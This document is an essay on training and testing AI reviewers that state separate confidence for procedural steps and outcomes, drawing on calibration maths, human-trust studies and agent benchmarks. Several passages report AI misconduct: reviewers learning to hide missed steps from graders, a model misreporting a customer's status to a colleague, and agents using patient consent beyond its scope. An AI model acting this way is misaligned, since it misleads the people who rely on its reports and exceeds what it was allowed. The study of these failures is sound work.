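Separate credit removes an incentive to skip steps. Suppose the reviewer carries out the steps itself and gets them all right 90% of the time. If it honestly states 90%, its average procedural penalty is 0.09. A reviewer that always skipped one step that didn't affect the result, and stated 0%, would receive no penalty. If the whole output shared one reward, and T depended only on the result, training would favour skipping the step. For the same reason, T should reward correct steps as well as a correct recommendation.

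Each penalty is a Brier score for a single case, and on average it is smallest when the reviewer states the true probability. Let p be the probability that all the steps are correct, given everything the reviewer can see. The penalty is (1 − a)² with probability p and a² otherwise, so its average is

p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a² = (a − p)² + p(1 − p)

The reviewer can't change p(1 − p) by stating a different figure, and the other term is zero only when a = p. The same argument applies to b and q, the probability that the result is right. Since the penalties are separate, the reviewer gains nothing by moving the two figures closer together.

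DCPO's absolute error lacks this property. For a patient whose renewal is right with probability 96%, the average absolute error is

0.96(1 − b) + 0.04b = 0.96 − 0.92b

This is smallest at b = 100%, so the reviewer would learn to state certainty. DCPO's mixed target reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The Brier penalty differs only slightly between high stated probabilities. For the same patient, it averages 0.0384 if the reviewer states 96%, 0.0393 at 99% and 0.0400 at 100%, so a developer would need many cases to teach the reviewer the difference. A logarithmic penalty also averages lowest at the true probability, but it is much larger for confident mistakes.

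Many reinforcement learning methods, including DCPO, divide the rewards for each problem by their standard deviation, which can undo all this. A patient's blood result is the same in all eight of the reviewer's attempts at her file, so Y is the same too. After the division, a file with a right result pushes b up about as strongly as a file with a wrong result pushes it down. With 96 right results in every 100, b drifts towards 100%. Without the division, the push is proportional to the error. At b = 96%, the 96 right results push b up by a total of 96 × 0.04 = 3.84, and the four wrong ones push it down by 4 × 0.96 = 3.84, so b stays at 96%. CALIBER leaves out the division, and a reviewer's training should do the same. The training would probably also need CALIBER's separate early phase, because figures that hardly vary between attempts give it little to compare.

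### Building split cases

If the steps and the result nearly always agree in the training files, a reviewer can do well by giving the same confidence figure for both. In the bank's example, both are right or both are wrong in 890 of 1,000 files. A developer can create more cases where the two differ by editing files in pairs, with one edit that changes a fact but not the paperwork and another that breaks a step but leaves the facts unchanged.

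| Renewal request | S | Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| All items complete, potassium normal | 1 | 1 |
| Same paperwork, potassium dangerously low | 1 | 0 |
| Potassium normal, label never compared with the pharmacy record | 0 | 1 |
| Label never compared, potassium dangerously low | 0 | 0 |

The potassium result doesn't appear in the file, so the text is the same in the top two rows, and the reviewer can't learn to tell them apart and shouldn't be trained to. It can only learn how often such a file turns out badly, so the training data has to mix good and bad outcomes in realistic proportions. If the developer makes one bad copy of every good file, the reviewer will learn to state 50%. To get back to 96%, each bad copy should count only 1/24 as much as a good one.

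Other edits should change something the reviewer can see but the protocol doesn't cover. For example, the developer could change the date of the last blood test from two years ago to last week and add a normal result. Every protocol item is complete in both versions, so procedural confidence should stay the same while outcome confidence rises. Pairs like this teach the reviewer to notice when a recent test is missing. The labels still have to come from real patients, because the developer can't tell from an edited date how much a recent test reduces the risk.

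When the developer breaks a step, the fault must leave a trace in the file. For example, the developer could run the bank's sanctions search on a misspelt name and keep the search log. The importer is still honest, so the result is right, but the reviewer could spot the misspelling in the log.

The reviewer may also learn to detect signs of editing. For example, if deleting an entry always leaves a gap in the log's numbering, the reviewer may look for gaps instead of missing checks. Staff could produce more natural examples by processing some files again with deliberate mistakes. Testing the reviewer on split cases kept out of training is then the only way to tell whether it learned the distinction between procedure and outcomes or just the signs of editing.

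### Late, missing and misleading labels

Labels for the steps are available from logs and repeat checks soon after a review, but outcome labels may take years. A developer can still train on every file by applying the procedural penalty to all of them and the outcome penalty only where the outcome is known.

But the known outcomes may be unrepresentative. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients have dangerously low potassium. Doctors test the 200 patients they are most worried about and find 20 of the 40. A reviewer trained on those 200 would learn a rate of 10%, although the true rate is 4% overall and 2.5% among the untested. Testing a random sample of patients would avoid this. The bank has a harder problem, because it never sees what a rejected customer would have done.

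Training can use an earlier signal in place of the final outcome, as VL-Calibration did with image measurements. A bank might use whether its staff reported the account as suspicious within six months. The reviewer would then learn to estimate the probability of a report, which could be far from the probability of laundering, so its note should describe the figure as the probability of a report.

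Letting the reviewer write "outcome not assessed" causes a problem in training. If those words carry no penalty, the reviewer would learn to write them on every file, because any honest figure between 0% and 100% carries some penalty on average. A small fixed penalty wouldn't solve this. If it were 0.09, the reviewer would do best to write "outcome not assessed" whenever its honest figure lay between 10% and 90%, even with excellent evidence for that figure. The clinic should decide in advance which kinds of file have enough outcome data, and require a figure for those.

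Graders who see only the paperwork can make both labels unreliable. If physicians judge renewals from the reviewer's own notes, as they did in Utah's pilot, the outcome label Y becomes a second opinion on those notes, and the two confidences will converge even though they are penalized separately. The step label S becomes unreliable in a similar way if the grader accepts a ticked box as proof of a sanctions search. To keep the labels separate, the developer needs logs or repeated checks for S and facts from outside the file for Y.

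Even a separate grader makes mistakes, and the reviewer will learn to predict them. The Brier penalty is smallest at the probability that the grader will mark the steps correct, whether or not they are. If the steps are correct in 90% of files and the grader passes all of those plus 30% of the faulty ones, the reviewer will learn to state

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 93%

A developer who knows the grader's error rate can correct for this if the errors don't depend on how the reviewer writes, but they may depend on it. The tidy wrong solution in the mathematics example earned a high process score, and a reviewer trained on such scores could learn to write notes that hide a missed step. Separate credit helps only partly, because T still trains the notes and may come from the same grader.

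OpenAI's experiment with a weak grader is encouraging because the model's confessions became more honest while its answers got worse. But the experiment concerned breaches that the model could recognise. Neither the reviewer nor a grader reading its notes can tell from a clean copy of a passport that the original is forged. The developer would have to send a random sample of files to investigators who can call the issuing office, then use their findings to train the reviewer's confidence about outcomes.

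## How should the two be put to the people who rely on the review?

Even accurate figures for the steps and the result help a doctor only if she knows which is which. Research on how people read AI confidence suggests that many readers won't know unless the note states it explicitly.

### What readers think the number means

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they understood "confidence" in several ways. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during their interview. Eight people can't show how common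 each reading is, but the bank's manager and colleague disagreed about "98%" in much the same way.

The researchers then showed 5,151 US adults a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw the words "high confidence" or "low confidence" with the answer, while others saw 85% or 30%, a list of sources or nothing extra. Before they learned whether the answer was right, participants trusted the chatbot slightly more with the words than with the percentages. This is a weak argument for using words, because some of the answers were wrong and deserved less trust.

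Across formats, a high-confidence signal raised readers' average rating of the answer's accuracy only from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. If the difference between 85% and 30% matters so little to readers, few will react to the difference between 99% and 96%. A statement like "About 4 in 100 similar patients should stop this drug" is probably harder to overlook.

Words alone are too coarse for this purpose. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people interpret five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", consistently enough for the phrases to serve as a standard scale. But 99% and 96% would both count as "very likely".

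### Explanations that persuade without informing

A longer explanation can make readers more confident without making them better at spotting mistakes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers and explanations from three older models, including GPT-3.5, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

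When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75–78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that was missing from their explanations.

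A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version only named the answer and stated how sure the model was. People trusted the longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They judged the answers better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, although their own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate. The researchers simulated this matching afterwards by keeping only the responses where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence.

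Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. Each student judged eight answers in each condition, so the difference is about four judgments out of 152 and could easily be chance, but the justifications did not visibly help these students.

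For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used AI judges in place of people. Rewriting a justification in a clearer style didn't reliably expose errors, and making the least confident answers sound unsure worked no better than making every answer sound unsure. New information did help. On factual questions, the judges' score rose by 2.6 to 8.6 points when a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that were easy and hard to judge without the justification. A reviewer's note should therefore benefit more from a checked fact than from a more careful tone.

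Showing an AI's reasoning can increase people's trust in it even when they know it lacks important information. In an experiment described in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that the AI had no information about personality fit, a crucial part of the decision. They agreed with it 77.3% of the time when it gave no reasoning and about 81.5% when it did. A doctor could likewise trust the reviewer more after reading a careful account of how it checked the label and the pharmacy record, even though neither contains the patient's potassium level.

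*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a test of two signals. The 192 participants were given eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, a second saw one figure for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a figure for each supporting or opposing argument, and a fourth saw shading on uncertain words. With the diagram, the share of questions on which people clicked a link to check the answer fell from 55.7% to 31.8%, and people also searched the web less. Accuracy did not improve in any group.

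People may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking, and a reviewer's list of steps with a percentage beside each could have the same effect. But all the numbers in that experiment were about the same answer. None of these studies gave readers one number for the steps and another for the result, so they apply to a two-part note only by analogy.

### When professionals follow wrong advice

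Expertise and training don't fully prevent over-reliance. In a trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who got error-free advice. This difference measures the harm of bad advice relative to good advice, not relative to no advice.

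*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which taught the radiologists to trust the system. A doctor who has seen hundreds of good renewals may come to trust an AI reviewer in the same way.

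Step-by-step reasoning may help experts who can check it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with its reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. But the diagnoses shown with reasoning were also more accurate (80% were right, compared with 75% of those shown without it). Among cases where the advice was equally good in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

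Over-reliance also occurs in legal work. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) mentions a Turkish enforcement office that preferred an AI's rent calculation to undisputed documents.

Some professionals make the opposite mistake and rely on AI too little. Gies Business (2026), the business school of the University of Illinois, describes research in which auditors who felt that AI threatened their skills discounted good AI-supported advice. In a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' cases for specialists, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports no sign that physicians simply copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. A review note should help readers decide when to rely on the AI, because a general warning could make people like the auditors ignore good advice along with bad.

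### What the EU's oversight rule requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it properly.

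These duties don't apply yet. The amendments adopted in 2026 postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with certain uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

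A prescription reviewer that counts as a medical device could fall into the second group. A bank's check on a new business customer, or a company's check on its own contracts, may not be high-risk. Each organisation has to work this out from the system's intended use.

A doctor who mistakes 99% confidence in the steps for the chance that the drug is safe has misinterpreted the output. A two-part note is one way to prevent this, though Article 14 doesn't require separate figures for the steps and the result. Awareness of automation bias is probably not enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had training and still did worse with flawed advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point, citing a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen. People's decisions were no more accurate when they saw an algorithm's risk score alongside a defendant's file, and in some conditions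 the racial disparities in those decisions grew.

### What to put in the note

The person who signs usually wasn't there when the reviewer did its work, much like an auditor who takes over a data test that a colleague built. *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (2026) reports an experiment in which auditors who inherited a test were less likely to act sceptically when it raised a warning of fraud. Information about how the colleague had developed the test, such as a short memo, offset this effect. A review note with five parts could do the same for the person who signs.

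1. **Steps checked, and against which standard.** This is where the procedural confidence belongs. The standard needs a date or version number, because a model may confidently apply old rules. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three AI systems on 60 cases in Indian contract law. ChatGPT gave confident wrong answers in 4 cases, Perplexity in 9 and Meta AI in 19. Meta AI often applied rules from before an amendment, with an average stated confidence of 9.1 out of 10.
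2. **Steps not checked.** These include steps the reviewer could not complete and obvious checks that the procedure leaves out. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which showing people where and why an AI might fail improved their decisions about relying on it more than a general account of its reasoning did.
3. **Inputs taken on trust.** The reader needs to know which facts would undermine the review if they were false, such as a patient's claim to take no other drugs.
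4. **Whether the reviewer assessed the result, and on what evidence.** The outcome confidence belongs here if there is enough evidence for a figure. Otherwise the note should state "not assessed", or "does not apply" for a lottery.
5. **What finding would change the verdict.** This gives the reader something to look for, and makes it easier to see whether another check is worth the trouble.

Nobody has tested this set of five parts. The reasons for using it come from the experiments above and from the different ways a review can go wrong.

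### Three sample notes

For the import company's account, the bank's reviewer could write "Approved, 98% confident", or it could write:

> I am 98% confident that all four items on the January 2026 account-opening list are complete and correct. I did not check whether the passport is genuine, as the list requires only a copy. I took the owner's account of where the money comes from on trust. I did not assess how the account is likely to turn out, because the bank has no reliable figures on similar accounts. My verdict would change if the issuing office had no record of this passport.

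The manager still gets the 98%, now attached to a dated list. The colleague who decides how closely to watch the account learns that the decision can't be made from that figure, and that one call to the issuing office could settle whether the passport is genuine. If the bank's lawyers know that the rules changed in June, they can also see from the date that the reviewer used an old list.

For the chlorthalidone patient, the short version is "Approved, 99%". The longer one is:

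> I am 99% confident that all items in version 3 of the renewal protocol are complete and correct. I did not check the patient's potassium; her last blood test was two years ago, and the protocol doesn't require a newer one. I relied on her report that she has no side effects. The result is 96% likely to be right, based on last year's blood tests of 3,000 similar patients. A potassium level below the clinic's limit would change the verdict.

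The doctor gets the two figures and learns which test result would mean stopping the drug. She can order the test and act on the result without rereading the whole file.

In the third case, a company is about to buy accounting software, and its lawyers have listed 12 clauses that the contract must contain. The right result is a contract that protects the company as the lawyers intend. The reviewer could write "Approved, compliant, 97% confident", or:

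> I am 97% confident that all 12 clauses are present and match the company's June 2026 wording. I did not check Schedules B and C, which the contract refers to but which are not in the file. I assumed that the person signing for the supplier has the authority to do so. I only partly assessed whether the cap on liability is valid. It appears valid under the statute as amended in March 2026, but I did not search court decisions and have no basis for a confidence figure. A schedule that overrides the cap, or a later amendment, would change the verdict.

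The director who signs for the company learns that part of the contract is missing, which even a perfect check of the 12 clauses would not reveal. The company's lawyer can also see which version of the law the reviewer used and decide whether to search for court decisions. With the one-line version, the lawyer would have to repeat the review to find out that part of the contract was missing or which version of the law was used.

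### Words that blur the two claims

Accountants avoid "certify" in a report on agreed checks because it suggests an opinion they haven't formed. An AI reviewer should be as careful with some common words.

| Word | What a reader may think | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Verified" | Somebody confirmed that the passport is genuine | "The name on the passport matches the registration papers" |
| "Compliant" | The file meets every legal requirement | "The file meets all four items on the January 2026 list" |
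| "Approved" | The reviewer vouches for the customer | "The bank's rules allow it to open the account. Result not assessed" |

"Verified" is the most misleading of these, because it can describe anything from glancing at a document to calling the office that issued it. The reviewer should name the standard whenever it uses "compliant". "Approved" is harder to avoid, since the bank's software probably needs a yes or no before it can open the account. The reviewer should use the word only for that decision.

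"Confident" needs the same care. Warren and colleagues recommend explaining to users what a confidence score represents and how the system arrived at it.

### One record for three readers

The person who signs needs all five parts, starting with anything that requires a decision. For the doctor, that is the missing blood test. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex and read the output as simply correct or incorrect. Opening the note with eight successful checks makes this more likely.

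The patient needs to know what the clinic decided, why, and what she can do about it. A useful message might be: "We have renewed your prescription. This drug can lower your potassium without causing symptoms, and your last blood test was two years ago. Please book a test this week." The message should leave out the 99% figure, because it could reassure her about a risk it doesn't measure.

People affected by a decision are often poorly placed to find its mistakes. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers are the most likely to give an AI input that leads to errors and the least able to spot those errors. A customer the bank has turned down should therefore learn which document was missing or which fact to correct, as far as the law allows. Money-laundering laws often forbid a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, so the customer's version must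 sometimes leave out part of the reason.

A regulator needs enough detail to repeat the review: the version of the list, the search logs, the data behind any outcome figure, and the names of the people who accepted the remaining risk. It also needs totals across many files, since nobody can tell from a single note whether claims made at 98% confidence are usually true. The organisation should produce the patient's, doctor's and regulator's versions from the same stored record. Otherwise, the patient could read that a renewal is safe while the doctor reads that it carries a 4% risk.

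### Caveats that nobody reads

The obvious objection is that busy people will skip four of the five parts. Standing warnings have a poor record. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that the major chatbots all carry a warning to double-check their answers, yet people often accept wrong answers without question. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged wording made people accept fewer AI answers but didn't make their decisions more accurate. A caveat on every file can therefore go unread, or make readers doubt good and bad approvals alike.

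The first remedy is to reserve warnings for the files that need them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 renewal requests come from patients without a recent blood test. Eight of those patients should stop the drug, and no one else needs to. If every note carries the warning, only 1 in 125 warnings concerns a patient who should stop, compared with 1 in 25 if only those 200 notes carry it. General limits, such as the reviewer's inability to examine patients, belong in a description of the system that doctors read once.

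"Outcome not assessed" is harder to handle because it may be true of every file at the bank. It should stay next to the procedural figure but not look like a warning, so that the reviewer can reserve the most prominent place in the note for facts specific to the file, such as a passport that expires next week.

The second remedy is to make checking easy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. The note could include the relevant part of the pharmacy record, a button for ordering the blood test, or the phone number of the passport office. Warren and colleagues cite studies in which people often ignored links to sources but engaged more with evidence in a drop-down panel on the same page.

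A clinic can also have its software block the prescription until the doctor orders the test or records why she doesn't need it. This works even if she skips the rest of the note, but she may learn to click through it, as people do with other pop-ups. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which making people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced over-reliance but didn't help them rely on it more appropriately. The clinic should use such stops sparingly and check how often doctors give the same reason for skipping the test.

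Leaving the decision to the reader also has risks. Hodge (2026) writes in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* that compliance teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine. Those teams may be careless in other ways, so the missing checks may not have caused the fines. But if a clinic's records show that doctors approve every flagged renewal within seconds, the clinic should assume that nobody is reading the flags and have the software hold those requests until a blood result arrives.

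## How would one test the two signals?

To test a reviewer that states two figures, a developer needs one answer key for whether every step was correct and another for whether the result was right. Most tests of AI agents have only a key for results. Researchers have begun to add one for steps, but they are testing agents that do the work themselves, so their findings apply to a final reviewer only by analogy.

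### Successes that broke the rules

τ-bench is a set of simulated customer-service tasks. An agent talks to a customer played by another language model, and it succeeds mainly if the company's database ends in the correct state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, added a grade for procedure, which they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each retail and airline task, and had GPT-5 judge the transcripts.

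Four of the checks concern integrity:

- **Policy compliance:** the agent's actions followed the company's rules.
- **Policy faithfulness:** what the agent told the customer about those rules was true.
- **Execution consistency:** the agent did what it claimed to have done.
- **Data faithfulness:** the agent correctly reported the prices, dates and other facts it had looked up.

Two further checks test whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Each check scores 1 or 0, and the final score multiplies all six by the original success score, so a single violation makes the final score 0.

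| Model and task | Successes | Successes without a violation | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by seven points when only success counted, but trailed it by 11 points when violations counted too. Counting violations lowered reliability even more. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of retail tasks, but did so without any violation on only 24%, and no model exceeded 24%.

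In one corrupt success, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member of the airline's loyalty scheme. GPT-5 looked up her record, which listed her as a regular member, but described her as Gold in its note to a human colleague. The model got full marks because the database was unchanged. The colleague, like anyone who relies on a reviewer's note, could have acted on the error. In the false claims of success that Advani counted, by contrast, the task itself had failed.

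Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 124 of them as corrupt, so the judge's flags were rarely wrong. This doesn't show how many violations the judge missed, because nobody reports reading the successes it had passed.

The reading also exposed mistakes in the answer key for results. In one task, a customer wanted to cancel a ticket, which the rules did not allow. GPT-5 refused and offered her a new booking, which they did allow. She accepted, and the run counted as a success only because the simulation ended before GPT-5 could make the booking. Under the key, any change to the database counted as a failure.

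Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs written rules and can't cover the unwritten standards of experts. It also can't detect bad reasoning that happens to produce correct conduct, and it treats all violations as equally serious, which can matter a lot. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for broken rules in runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Of the 723 breaches, 449 consisted of a Claude model writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message, which would worry a compliance manager far less than an invented refund.

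*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested some newer models on 47 simulated cases built from the records of real patients who needed help getting care, such as a new walker. As the agent takes each action, an ordinary program checks that the agent has permission and evidence for it and that the action isn't prohibited. Of 1,974 runs by 14 models, 921 reached every required outcome, but 254 of those (28%) broke a rule. That share rose from 11% in the easiest cases to 45% in the hardest.

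Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but it broke a rule in 36% of those successful runs. GPT-5.6 Terra reached them in 53.9% of its runs and broke a rule in 14% of those. Most permission failures involved consent. In one, a patient had allowed the agent to deal with his primary care office, and the agent used that consent to book an appointment at a wheelchair clinic.

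BABA-Bench reports outcomes and rule-breaking separately, so it suits a test of two signals better than a benchmark whose score drops to zero for either kind of failure. But the program can grade only what its builders could specify exactly, and it leaves out 134 rules of conduct that call for judgment.

### Correct steps that look wrong

A reviewer can also mistake an unfamiliar procedure for a faulty one. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) tested this with school algebra in *Beyond the Answer Key*. To solve 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, most people would first subtract 2x from both sides. Doubling both sides first, to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, is unusual but equally valid.

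The researchers asked three small open models whether the final answer was right, whether every step was valid and where the first error was. The models accepted 92–98% of valid solutions that used the usual approach. GPT-OSS 20B rejected 75.6% of the valid but unusual solutions, Qwen3-14B rejected 83.9% and Phi-4-Reasoning rejected 85.3%.

Some solutions were split cases, with a wrong step but the right answer. Phi-4-Reasoning judged the answer correct 99% of the time when the rest of the working was conventional, but only 57% of the time when the working was unusual. Its assessment of the steps apparently affected its assessment of the answer, which it could have checked by putting the number back into the equation. A reviewer with the same fault would lower its confidence in the outcome whenever a file looked unusual.

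Training helped the two models unevenly. After training on explanations refined by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 20B accepted 94.7% of the valid unusual solutions, up from 24.4%, but detected the wrong step in only 56.7% of the unusual split cases, down from 72.0%. Phi-4-Reasoning improved on both measures. Taking a majority vote of seven answers made the untrained GPT-OSS 20B much worse at judging the steps of unusual solutions, because voting reinforces a model's consistent mistakes.

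The study covers only linear equations, and larger models may do much better. Even so, a reviewer's test set should include files where staff used a permitted but rare route. For example, the bank's list might let a company prove its address with a lease, even though nearly every company sends a utility bill. Each of the reviewer's two figures should be about the same whichever document a company sends, unless companies that send leases have different outcomes.

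### Scoring the two figures

Suppose a reviewer judges the steps perfectly. It writes 95% when they are correct and 5% when they are not, and copies the same number into the outcome field. Its procedural Brier score is 0.05² = 0.0025 on every file.

A developer tests it on a set divided equally among the four combinations of correct or faulty steps and right or wrong results. In half the files the steps and the result agree, and the copied number scores 0.0025. In the split cases it is off by 0.95 and scores 0.9025. The outcome score is therefore

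0.5 × 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.9025 = 0.4525

Writing 50% on every file would have scored 0.25, so the copied number is worse than no information.

Ordinary files nearly hide this fault. In the bank's batch of 1,000, the steps and the result agree in 890 files and differ in 110, which gives an outcome score of

(890 × 0.0025 + 110 × 0.9025) / 1,000 = 0.1015

A reviewer that states the batch's average success rate on every file scores 0.0948. Chance alone could produce such a small difference in a batch of this size.

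The balanced set can also be unfair to a good reviewer. For example, an honest reviewer's only information might be which of the bank's files have faulty steps, so it writes 90% for clean files and 60% for faulty ones.

| How the reviewer fills in the outcome field | Balanced set | Bank's batch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copies its procedural figure | 0.4525 | 0.1015 |
| Writes the average success rate for the set | 0.2500 | 0.0948 |
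| Writes 90% or 60%, depending on the steps | 0.3350 | 0.0930 |

The honest reviewer has the best score on the real batch but scores worse than a constant answer of 50% on the balanced set, where only half of the clean files have a right result. The developer should therefore build the balanced set from split cases with a visible clue to the result, such as the date of the last blood test, and use it to test whether the two figures can move separately. To measure calibration, the developer needs a separate sample of ordinary files in their natural proportions.

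Sorting the ordinary files by whether their steps were sound also reveals copying. In the bank's batch, the copying reviewer states 5% outcome confidence on all 20 files with faulty steps, yet 12 of them have the right result. That gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only 20 files.

### Finding out how files turned out

Because laundering can take three years to detect, the bank should score only accounts that have been open that long. By then the bank will probably have a newer model. The bank can give that model the old files, without anything added after the approval, and compare the model's figures with what happened.

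Other results never appear. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only by releasing them. It also cites research on lending, in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented an algorithm's accuracy for all applicants. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medicine had already named a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when only selected patients get the test that determines whether they are ill.

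Suppose a clinic's reviewer approves 900 of 1,000 renewals, and later blood tests show that 36 of those approvals were wrong. The clinic never tests the 100 patients whose renewals the reviewer held back. Renewal would therefore have been right for between 864 and 964 of the 1,000 patients, and the data can't narrow this range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by adding assumptions. Roughly, every kind of case must have some chance of being observed, and among cases that look alike, the observed ones must resemble the rest. The clinic can make both assumptions true by choosing patients for blood tests at random.

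Random checks don't have to be equally frequent for all files. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, propose auditing every decision whose confidence falls below a threshold and a random share of the others. Suppose the clinic tests the 200 patients with the lowest outcome confidence and 5% of the other 800, which is 40 patients. It finds 16 wrong renewals in the first group and one in the second. Each patient in the second group had a 1 in 20 chance of a test, so that one error stands for 20:

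16 + 1/0.05 = 36 wrong renewals, or 3.6%

The unweighted rate, 17 out of 240, would have been 7.1%. The estimate of 36 is still rough because more than half of it comes from a single patient.

Gibbs and colleagues also use the errors to adjust the threshold, so that only a chosen share of all errors escapes the audit. If that share is 10% and the clinic spot-checks 5% of confident decisions, an error found in a spot check raises the threshold 170 times as much as an error found below the threshold lowers it. The method works even if the reviewer's confidence is badly calibrated, though better figures usually save audits. The gap between the target share and the expected share that escapes is at most

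(1/η + 1/γ) / n

where η sets the size of the adjustments, γ is the spot-check rate and n is the expected number of errors. With η at 0.1 and γ at 0.05, the guarantee is only good to within ten percentage points after 300 errors. At four wrong renewals per 100, that takes 7,500 patients.

The method assumes that the auditor is always right. Physicians who see only the AI's notes, as in Utah's pilot, couldn't meet that assumption.

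### Who decides what was right?

Someone has to decide whether a blood test result should have stopped the drug. The clinic could ask two doctors to judge each case separately, without seeing the reviewer's figures, and report how often they agree. Agreement can be poor even on simple questions. In BABA-Bench, two people judged whether each agent had claimed in its closing summary that the work was complete. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.48, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect. If the doctors did no better, the reviewer's outcome score would depend heavily on which doctor had judged the case.

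Some questions have no observable answer. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is about predicting neurological recovery when treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. It scores patients with known outcomes in the ordinary way, uses experts' guesses for the others, and treats the two groups separately. A bank could likewise ask investigators whether a company it turned down was a front, but it should keep their opinions separate from the records of real accounts.

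Testers also shouldn't grade each decision by its result, because results depend partly on luck, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out. A reviewer punished for every harmed patient would learn to hold too many requests.

### Letting an AI judge the files

Human checks are expensive, so developers often ask another language model to decide whether the reviewer was right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If θ is the true share of right answers, the judge will on average report

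0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ

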